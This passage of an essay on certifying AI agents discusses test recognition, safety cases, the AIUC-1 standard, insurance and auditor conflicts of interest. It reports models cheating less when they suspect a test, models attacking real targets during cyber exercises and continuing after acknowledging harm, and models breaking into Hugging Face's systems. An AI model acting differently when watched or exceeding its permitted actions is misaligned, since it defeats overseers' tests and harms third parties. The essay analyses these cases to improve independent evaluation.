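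OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an extreme case of the first effect. In 89% of its runs in AISI's 100 scenarios, the model wrote in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) still calls its behaviour concerning. The actions clearly broke the rules of the exercise, and the model often took them while expressing uncertainty in its reasoning about whether the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. A certifier could therefore count failures in full and give less weight to passes when the model seems to have recognised the test.

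The second effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment measured agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the statement barely changed the rate, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if Fable 5.2 reacts the same way when it recognises a test without being told, a certifier could measure a cheating rate of 7% for an agent that cheats 34% of the time in deployment.

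*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 and concluded that the model's recognition that it was being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A certifier would need to know both to correct a test result.

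A certifier could repeat peralice's experiment on any agent, running the same tasks with and without the extra sentence. A large difference is a warning, but a small one proves little because the model may have recognised the test both times. Making the test hard to recognise is probably better, and this is easier when testing a refund agent than in a cyber exercise. The certifier can use the shop's old emails and a copy of its order system, whereas AISI had to imitate parts of the internet. After release, the certifier can compare the failure rate in the logs with the rate in the tests.

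### The disagreement of October 2026

In July 2026, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people during AISI's cyber tests. AISI and Anthropic each replayed the incident in simulation with several models and published their analyses on 23 October, AISI in a report by Järviniemi and colleagues and Anthropic in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). They drew different conclusions about test recognition.

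*Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on AI certification, reports that newer Anthropic models started the attack in 0 to 13% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. Anthropic doubts that the difference is due to models recognising the test. In its September analysis of the earlier incidents, Anthropic had found that adding alignment training reduced models' tendency to misread evidence in favour of continuing the task, which was one cause of such behaviour.

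Järviniemi and colleagues also found that newer models behaved better, but write that they "cannot confidently attribute" the improvement to better alignment. In their 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the full attack in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models' reasoning did so much more often. Because attacks fell as test recognition rose, these results can't show whether the newer models were better aligned or behaved better because they suspected a test.

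The models' stated reasons for stopping give Anthropic's reading some support. When the newer Anthropic models held back, their reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5's mostly cited practical obstacles. But a model that had recognised a test of its conduct might well also describe the attack as harmful or outside the task. The reasons also matter when a model has a clean score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never attempted the full attack, but it mostly cited practical obstacles, so its rate could rise where the obstacles are smaller.

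The results also vary widely with the set-up. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which scored 1% and 0.3% in AISI's scenarios, took severely harmful actions roughly 30% of the time when Anthropic simulated one of its own incidents. A certifier who ran only one of these tests would be badly misled about how the models behave in the other.

On either reading, AISI's replays also show that a certifier can't rely on asking an agent what it would do, and has to watch it do the task. The researchers stopped the task and asked the models whether continuing would harm a real person. Six of the seven models often continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would. The researchers gave Mythos 5 up to 16 more pieces of information showing that the target was real and unrelated to the exercise. Its answers improved, but it continued the attack in every run.

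### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about a particular use and divides it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence and assumptions. The vendor usually writes it and the certifier tries to find what is wrong with it. For the refund agent, the main claim might be that the shop's losses will stay within limits it has agreed to accept. Three smaller claims could support it:

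| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No single refund exceeds 200 dollars | The payment software's code, and tests just below and above the limit | The agent has no other way to pay |
| Ordinary mistakes cost at most 4,000 dollars a month | 3,000 clean tests, which allow 20 wrong refunds of up to 200 dollars | Future requests resemble the tests |
| An attack costs at most 10,000 dollars a day | A check in the payment software that stops the agent when the day's refunds reach that total | Nobody can raise the total without approval |

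The first and third claims hold even if the model recognises tests, because software enforces the limits. Only the second depends on the model's behaviour. This is a good reason to base as much of the safety case as possible on software limits. The shop can then use a model whose behaviour nobody fully understands, if the worst possible loss is small enough. The approach works less well for an agent that gives medical advice, because no spending limit can contain the harm.

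A safety case also shows which part of the argument fails when an assumption is false. If the shop starts accepting gift cards, the second claim needs new tests, but the other two still hold. However, the case covers only the dangers that someone thought of. The table above, for example, leaves out false promises made by email. The certifier should look for such omissions itself as well as check the evidence for the vendor's claims.

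Some developers already publish arguments of this kind about their models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a threat model and specific pathways to harm, then reviews evidence from usage, earlier models and the monitoring of training. A vendor could cite such a document to cover the model inside its agent and argue the rest of the case itself.

### What a certificate can truthfully claim

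A truthful certificate for the refund agent would make a narrower claim than "this agent is safe". It could state that a named version, with refunds capped at 200 dollars in the payment software, made no wrong payment in 3,000 independent tests based on the shop's emails from the past year, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate for requests of the same kind. For attacks, it could report only that two testers who had read the agent's instructions tried for ten days to obtain money and failed.

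It should also describe the certifier's access, including whether the certifier saw the vendor's failed tests, and any signs that the model recognised the tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For the refund agent, the assumptions would include the mix of requests, the list of tools and the limits in the payment software.

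The certificate can't give a failure rate for attackers in general or for kinds of requests the tests left out, and it can't guarantee that the model behaves the same way when it doesn't recognise a test. The shop can still decide to use the agent, because it knows roughly what ordinary mistakes could cost in a month and the most it could lose in a day.

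## Private certification without a legal mandate

The refund agent's vendor can already apply for a certificate made for AI agents, although no US federal law requires one. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, launched the AIUC-1 standard in July 2025. According to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), AIUC planned from the start to combine the standard with audits and liability insurance. One founder was an early Anthropic employee and another was chief operating officer of METR.

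### From application to certificate

AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six domains. The table follows Sigman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), but the questions for the refund agent are invented.

| Domain | What the assessment covers | A question for the refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data and privacy | Data policies, access controls and protection against leaks | Can one customer get another's address from the agent? |
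| Security | Adversarial testing, monitoring and defences against prompt injection | Can a note planted in a support ticket trigger a refund? |
| Safety | Third-party testing and human review of harmful outputs | Does a person review abusive replies? |
| Reliability | Tests for invented facts and unauthorised tool calls | Does the agent promise refunds that the policy rules out? |
| Accountability | Named owners, approval processes and plans for failures | Who may raise the 200-dollar limit? |
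| Society | Guardrails against cyberattacks, misuse and threats to national security | Can a customer use the agent to write malicious code? |

The vendor first chooses which agent to submit. AIUC's staff compare the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and help it fix any gaps. AIUC then tests the agent for problems such as prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. Finally, an outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the vendor conforms to the standard. Sigman, who works for the audit firm Schellman, says most organisations take four to eight weeks.

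Sensiba, an accounting firm that also audits against AIUC-1, says that the auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can be certified. An auditor could see from the refund agent's code whether software enforces the 200-dollar limit.

The total number of tests doesn't show how thoroughly a certification tested any one task. ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, a wiki page, quotes an announcement by the software company UiPath that its certification covered more than 2,000 risk scenarios. If only 100 of 2,000 scenarios involved a refund and the agent passed them all, the 95% upper bound on its rate of wrong refunds would still be about 3%. A buyer therefore needs to know how many tests covered the task it cares about.

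AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the audit of operational, legal and technical controls takes place once a year. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A vendor that updates its agent every week could still make a dozen changes between quarterly tests.

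Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows to include. A vendor could submit a version of the refund agent that only looks up orders for certification, then sell the shop one that also pays refunds. Documents alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society domains.

AIUC owns the standard. Outside contributors include Stanford, MIT, Google Cloud and Cisco, but AIUC accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, which creates conflicts of interest. Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, can get accreditation from a separate body.

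### Who holds the certificate

There seems to be no published total of certified companies. Those that have announced a certificate or appear as holders include the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, the customer-service company Intercom, UiPath and KPMG, the first of the Big Four accounting firms to get one. The accounting-software company BlackLine followed in November 2026, as Bramwell reported in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). Most of these companies sell to large businesses. The group involved is also fairly small, and roles in it overlap. ElevenLabs, for example, contributed to the standard, holds a certificate and buys insurance from AIUC.

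More firms can now do the audits. Schellman was the first, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. The British standards body BSI also offers the certification, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

In October 2026 AIUC joined with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) to offer a joint certification. The two describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). SOC 2 reports cover a supplier's general controls, under rules the AICPA governs, but not risks specific to agents.

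The partnership could affect the adoption of AIUC-1 more than its content. Many software vendors already get a SOC 2 report because their customers ask for one, and adding an agent assessment to that report is easier than persuading every buyer to ask for an unfamiliar certificate.

### A cheaper option: STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs STAR, a public registry where suppliers disclose their security controls. Its programme for AI systems is STAR for AI. At the first level, a company assesses itself and publishes the result. This costs much less than AIUC-1, but no independent party has to agree with the assessment. Publication still has some value because customers can compare the answers with what they see, and a competitor or former employee can challenge a false one.

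The registry also accepts stronger evidence. It already took ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and since July 2026 listed companies that hold AIUC-1 can display its trustmark (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Fieldguide, Inc* is one such entry. A buyer can find a self-assessment, a certificate for the organisation and a certificate for an agent in the same place, but a listing alone doesn't mean that anyone has tested an agent.

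### Why companies take part

Zeltser thinks the clearest reason to get AIUC-1 is that buyers ask for it. Large companies send their suppliers long security questionnaires, and a vendor with many customers may answer similar questions dozens of times. *AIUC-1*, a podcast interview with people from AIUC and Schellman, gives as one selling point that the 100-page audit report replaces about 70% of this exchange. The figure comes from those who sell the certificate, but the saving is plausible, and vendors would get it even if the agent became no safer.

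A small shop can't demand much from a vendor. It may still benefit if a large retailer has already demanded a certificate for the same agent, provided the shop runs the agent with the same tools and limits.

Contracts create another incentive. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other model developers offer similar terms, according to the Washington think tank CSIS in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Suppose the refund agent's vendor paid 20,000 dollars for the model last year, and a fault in the model causes losses of 300,000 dollars. The vendor could recover at most 20,000 dollars from the developer. The vendor bears the rest unless its own contract with the shop has a similar cap, which would leave the shop to bear it. A large customer may refuse such a cap unless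 the vendor has insurance.

Ordinary corporate insurance against AI-related damage is becoming harder to get. State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer's allegation alone that an agent was at fault could void the cover. In July 2026 Verisk, whose subsidiary writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents. Vendors that lose their ordinary cover will have more reason to buy a specialist policy from a company like AIUC and to accept its tests.

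### Can insurers price the risk?

Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, compares certified agents with cars that have airbags. The insurer charges less to insure a safer product, so the maker has a reason to improve it. Insurers have successfully encouraged safer products before. American car insurers, for instance, fund the crash-test institute whose ratings have influenced vehicle design for decades.

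To set the right discount for a certified agent, an insurer needs to know how often agents fail, how much a failure costs, and how much the certified controls reduce either. Car insurers have records of millions of crashes, but there seems to be no published comparison of losses from certified and uncertified agents.

Tests can replace some of the missing records. If the refund agent passes 3,000 independent tests, ordinary mistakes should cost at most about 4,000 dollars a month, as in the safety case, or 48,000 dollars a year. The insurer can use that figure to set a reasonable premium before seeing any claims. Guests from AIUC make a similar argument on the podcast Security & GRC Decoded, discussing statistical risk modelling and why past losses are a poor guide to AI.

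Rare, expensive failures are much harder to price. Suppose an insurer covers 100 agents for a year against a $1 million loss and receives no claims. The same calculation gives a 95% upper bound of 3% on each agent's annual chance of a loss, so the fair premium could be anything from almost nothing to $30,000. To bring the upper end down to $1,000, the insurer would need 3,000 claim-free years of cover, such as 1,000 agents for three years, and vendors would have replaced the models in most of those agents by then.

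Even this assumes that the agents fail independently, but many share a model. One fault in that model could produce thousands of claims at once, which is why CSIS compares AI with terrorism and pandemics as an insurance risk. The cost of a single failure also varies, in CSIS's examples, from 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to 1.5 billion dollars for Anthropic's copyright settlement.

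Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI, which CSIS regards as the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. In a 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London insurance market, most answers reflected opinion rather than data. Certification could help, because an insurer that has tested an agent and seen an audit of its code knows far more than one that relies on a questionnaire.

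Even with better information, insurers may not demand safety. CSIS discusses a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which concluded that cyber insurance had largely failed as a form of regulation. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and their security requirements were shallow and inconsistently enforced. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed more attacks. CSIS replies that cyber insurers never had the means to verify their customers' security or pool incident data, and that AI insurers could have both. Nobody has yet shown that this works for agents.

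AIUC offers coverage of up to $50 million per customer, and its competitor Armilla offers up to $25 million. An insurer with a $50 million limit pays the same whether an accident costs $50 million or $5 billion, so its premium gives the vendor no reason to prevent the larger accident.

Insurance doesn't yet give most companies any incentive to make their agents safer. In a July 2026 report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, AIUC estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents sits in older policies that cover agents without mentioning them. A company with such a policy pays the same premium however safe its agents are.

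The claim that insurers will price the risk well therefore seems right for frequent, small losses like wrong refunds, but premature for anything worse. Munich Re already sells a policy suited to these small losses, aiSure, which pays when a system exceeds an error rate agreed with the customer. The shop could buy such a policy for its refund agent because it can count errors and knows the most each one can cost.

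### The White House accord

Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, now have a voluntary arrangement of their own. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It consists of one page of terms and one of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

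1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
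4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The fourth layer addresses the risk that executives will ignore safety warnings. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Staff who report directly to a board committee can bypass executives who don't want to listen, but this helps only if the committee is willing to overrule those executives.

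The terms are much vaguer than those of AIUC-1. They don't define independence, so a company could appoint an auditor that earns most of its income from that company. They also don't specify what the auditor may see, so either ten days with a model or full access to staff and records could satisfy the third layer. Nobody has to publish the findings, so a company whose auditor reports a serious failure can keep it from customers and the public.

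The accord also sets no penalty and names no enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows for later laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

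The accord changes little for the shop because it concerns the company that trained the model and produces no certificate that the agent's vendor could show a customer. It could become more useful if the signatories agree on common audit criteria and publish the results, which certifiers could then reuse as evidence about the model.

### How far voluntary schemes can go

The best argument for voluntary schemes is that they can start and adapt quickly. Within sixteen months of its launch, the AIUC-1 standard, which AIUC revises every quarter, had several audit firms, large corporate customers and a partnership with the AICPA. Over the same period, EU legislators postponed the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027. American cyber law was slower still. Congress debated it from the mid-1990s into the 2020s and passed only narrow measures, while insurers' questionnaires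 shaped what many companies did.

Private assessors may also know more than officials. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises the usual argument that private assessors are closer to the technology than any agency and have to compete, so they can write better standards and keep them current. LawAI reports this as a case for government-licensed assessors, but it also applies to AIUC-1. The record of cyber insurance suggests that competition can also weaken standards, because insurers can compete by asking fewer questions.

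A voluntary scheme is easier to abandon than a mandatory one if it proves useless, and a vendor whose agent can do little harm doesn't have to pay for certification. But a vendor that expects to fail can decline to apply and keep selling its agent to anyone who doesn't ask for a certificate.

How much this matters depends on who is harmed when the agent fails. If the refund agent pays the wrong people, most of the loss falls on the shop, which chose the agent and could have insisted on a certificate, so voluntary certification is probably enough. It offers much less to people who never chose the agent. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that would have let it demand an audit or insurance beforehand. Hugging Face later asked for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community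 defences, but CSIS reports that OpenAI has not agreed.

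## Who chooses and pays the certifier

The company that wants a certificate usually chooses and pays the certifier. Vendors pay for AIUC-1 certification, for example, and the White House accord lets developers appoint their own external auditors. A certifier that refuses too many certificates may therefore lose customers to a more lenient one.

### A model of leniency

Suppose the certifier finds a serious fault in the refund agent. If it refuses the certificate, the vendor will go to a competitor. If it issues the certificate anyway, it keeps the vendor's future business, but someone may find out. Let V be the profit from that future business, q the chance of being caught, and L the loss if that happens, including fines, damages and business lost from other clients. The certifier gains from issuing the certificate when V > q × L.

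If the vendor would bring the certifier $100,000 of profit a year for four more years, V is $400,000. If L, the loss from being caught, is $2 million, honesty is more profitable than leniency only when q, the chance of being caught, exceeds 20%. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is $200,000, so leniency leaves the certifier $200,000 better off.

| Situation | V | L | Honesty pays if q exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
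| The example above | $400,000 | $2 million | 20% |
| The vendor must change certifier after one more year | $100,000 | $2 million | 5% |
| The certifier would owe larger damages | $400,000 | $8 million | 5% |
| The vendor is the certifier's main client | $1.5 million | $2 million | 75% |

The last row resembles the market for evaluating frontier models, where there are only a few possible clients.

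A certifier that is lenient with AI agents may be unlikely to be caught. Even when the certifier is honest, a certificate based on 3,000 clean tests is consistent with up to 20 wrong refunds a month, so a few wrong refunds don't show that the certifier was lenient. A certifier can also be lenient without lying, by agreeing to a narrow scope or by not looking very hard for attacks.

The model leaves out professional pride and conscience, which keep many people honest when cheating would be profitable. But credit ratings provide some evidence that V matters. One study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with an agency paid by investors. The gap between their ratings of the same company was larger when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

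### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) cite that study, among others, in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They ran a randomised trial of audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires certain polluting plants to hire private auditors. The auditors measure pollution three times a year and report to the regulator.

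Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the trial. Some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements, even though the existing safeguards looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their approval every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for a false report.

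The trial covered 473 plants over two years. About half of them came under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat checks earned more. The fee ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

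Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for boiler dust, but repeat checks showed that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up, though the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

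Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. This suggests that the false reports came from the incentives rather than a lack of skill. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at plants under the new rules when payment for accuracy began, which is weaker evidence that this payment helped by itself.

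Duflo and colleagues caution that the result may not apply in other sectors. The basic conflict of interest does carry over to AI, and repeating a test may be easier there because a second certifier can run exactly the same version of an agent. But repeating a test is a better check on the first certifier's work for ordinary requests than for attacks, because the first team may have missed an attack simply through bad luck.

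Gujarat also had a regulator that imposed serious penalties and more than enough willing auditors, both of which AI certification often lacks. The regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the trial, so plants had reason to fear an honest report. In the first year, 42 audit firms were working, and the new scheme had more volunteers than it needed.

### The TRUSTe privacy seal

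TRUSTe, a certification scheme for websites, was private and voluntary, which makes it closer to today's agent certificates. It charged sites up to $7,999 a year for a seal certifying to visitors that the site met its privacy standards. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal in a sample of about half a million popular sites.

Edelman took his measure of trustworthiness from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites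 with downloads or sign-up forms.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the worst sites are especially keen to get a seal. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, so it did little to keep them out. In January 1998 it had 28 certified sites, none of which failed the later tests. By January 2006 it had 1,554, and 3.4% failed. It had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without requiring any member to make a change.

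TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy. TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict software downloads or the number of emails, so some of the failing sites may have followed them all. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. These are fair objections to treating the 5.4% as a rate of privacy violations, but they don't explain why sites with the seal did worse than other sites on the same tests. Few visitors would have expected a certified site to install spyware.

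The fee alone doesn't explain TRUSTe's poor results. A rival seal, BBBOnLine, charged applicants up to $7,000 a year but examined them in more detail, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample failed. The sample is too small to establish that its sites were better than average, but they clearly didn't show TRUSTe's problem. However, BBBOnLine lost the market. It had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates in total, and later stopped accepting new applicants.

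The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, brought a case on a different point. TRUSTe had promised to recertify every company each year, but the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved in March of that year, required TRUSTe to pay $200,000 and keep more detailed records of its certification of children's privacy practices. The payment was less than $200 for each review TRUSTe allegedly missed. TRUSTe also risked penalties of up to $16,000 for each future violation of the order, but in 2006 a certifier risked little by skipping a review.

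AIUC-1 requires outside testing, so it should be harder for a bad agent to pass than it was for a bad website to get TRUSTe's seal. A weak certificate for agents could still stay in use for years, as TRUSTe's did. Researchers could check for this by running the same tests on certified and uncertified agents and comparing the failure rates, as Edelman did with websites.

### Jobs, access and other rewards

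Besides paying fees, a developer can offer jobs to an evaluator's staff or refuse to let the evaluator test its next model. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, do not cover many of these incentives.

The rules include a question about whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer, but none about recent jobs or pending offers. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, METR could answer "no" even though one of the evaluators was discussing a job at Anthropic. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

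A certifier's ties to a developer's competitors can matter too. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that the interpretability company Goodfire would work inside OpenAI to assess it. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the stake, the forum's rules would require disclosure but wouldn't bar the work.

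The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators who work inside frontier companies should not belong to such a company, do other significant business with it or accept payment that depends on their findings. A flat fee would satisfy the last condition, but the evaluator could still hope for another contract.

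Some evaluators would lose less if developers stopped working with them. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the AI safety group Redwood wrote that losing the group's official relationships with developers would be disappointing but would not threaten its existence. In the model, such a group has a small V, so even a small chance of being caught would keep it honest.

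### What each remedy changes

**Random assignment** lowers V because the vendor can no longer reward a lenient certifier by hiring it again. The certifiers on the list must be competent to assess the agent, so the refund agent should go only to firms that understand payment fraud. Random assignment achieves little if the vendor can switch to a rival certification scheme whenever it dislikes the certifier it gets.

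Under **pooled funding**, vendors pay into a common fund, which pays the certifiers. The fund can set a fee that covers proper testing, which the market price in Gujarat did not. Vendors could still shop for a lenient certifier, so pooled funding needs to be combined with random assignment. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends that an independent non-profit run such a fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would set criteria for assessors, including a record of adversarial testing and good internal security. A voluntary fund would depend on developers continuing to contribute.

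**Repeat checks** raise q. Suppose an overseer retests 20% of certified agents, as in Gujarat, and each retest has an 80% chance of exposing a certificate that the certifier should have refused. The chance of being caught is then 16%, below the 20% needed in the original example. The overseer would have to retest more than a quarter of the agents, or combine the retests with a measure that lowers V. Retests can't detect whether the scope was too lenient, so the overseer should also check what the certifier left out.

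**Rotation** limits how long a certifier can keep a client. It lowers V, and a new certifier may find what the old one overlooked. But Gujarat had a three-year limit, and the audits were still false. A reputation for leniency remains valuable under rotation because it attracts other clients. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation of companies' financial auditors, but the 2002 reform did not include it. For AI agents, each change would also mean paying a new team to learn how the system works.

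**Disclosure of fees** does little to change the certifier's incentives, but it lets buyers take them into account. The most useful disclosures would probably be the share of the certifier's income that comes from the vendor and the number of applicants the certifier has refused. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that assessors should disclose commercial relationships before they start, and that a firm's objectivity is questionable if it helped design the controls it is assessing. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules if they kept out less qualified rivals. An insurer or large retailer can use these disclosures, but a small shop is unlikely to read them.

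**A public overseer of auditors** can raise both q and L. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put auditors of public companies under a non-profit body that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and fines them. The audited company still pays its auditor, so V remains. Edelman suggests that a government could also keep private certifiers but make them liable for negligence, and have a regulator collect and publish complaints about the companies they certify.

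If only one remedy were available for narrow agents like the refund agent, repeat checks would be a good choice. They are cheap to run on software and don't require competing vendors to agree on who certifies whom. For frontier models, one client can provide most of a certifier's income, so the certifier can gain from leniency even when checks are frequent. Random assignment and pooled funding matter more for these models.

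### A clearinghouse for AI audits

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines several of these remedies. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Developers that opt in would pay fees to fund the system, including support for new audit firms. The government would oversee the auditors directly.

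The proposal is aimed at companies that develop models, but a clearinghouse could treat the refund agent the same way. The agent's vendor would apply and pay the fee, and the clearinghouse would choose a qualified certifier.

Because the scheme is voluntary, developers can stay out unless customers, insurers or the law require an audit. The clearinghouse would also have to withstand political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and presents overseeing private auditors as something agencies can still do. But an administration that can pressure an agency could also try to influence which auditors the clearinghouse accredits.

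Independent auditors can also ask the wrong questions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much.

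### The British choice

The UK government has started with the people who audit AI systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers three ways to improve "AI assurance", a broad term for services that check whether AI systems can be trusted. None of them involves certifying AI products.

| Option | What someone checks | Main benefit | Main obstacle |
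| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional certification | An individual's knowledge and skills | Customers can tell that a firm employs qualified people | Training and agreed skills are still lacking |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Different firms' services become more consistent | It is slow and costly, and methods are still changing |
| Accreditation | A firm's competence, impartiality and consistency | The firm gains credibility at home and abroad | Few suitable standards exist |

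DSIT chose to start with professional certification because it judged the market too immature for certifying methods or accrediting firms. Certifying a method now could suggest that experts agree on it when they don't, and make firms slower to improve it. DSIT also points to the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval took six months to a year on average and many firms found the cost prohibitive. Accreditation requires standards, and the UK's accreditation service, UKAS, was only piloting accreditation for firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001.

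Even professional certification will take time. DSIT thought it might be premature to set up a regulated profession immediately. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), an AI Assurance Consortium launched in June 2026. In its first year, it is to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills that different roles need, and map the information that assessors need from clients. UKAS has continued to develop accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers.

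The choice is reasonable if the main problem is a shortage of skills. DSIT reports that British assurance firms struggle to find people who combine knowledge of AI, law and governance. But better skills don't remove the incentive to please a client. Gujarat's auditors had the required degrees and had their approval renewed regularly, yet they still filed false reports. A qualification would help more if auditors could lose it for signing a false certificate. Unlike a voluntary code, that would give the individual auditor something to lose, as well as the firm.

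### When experts are scarce

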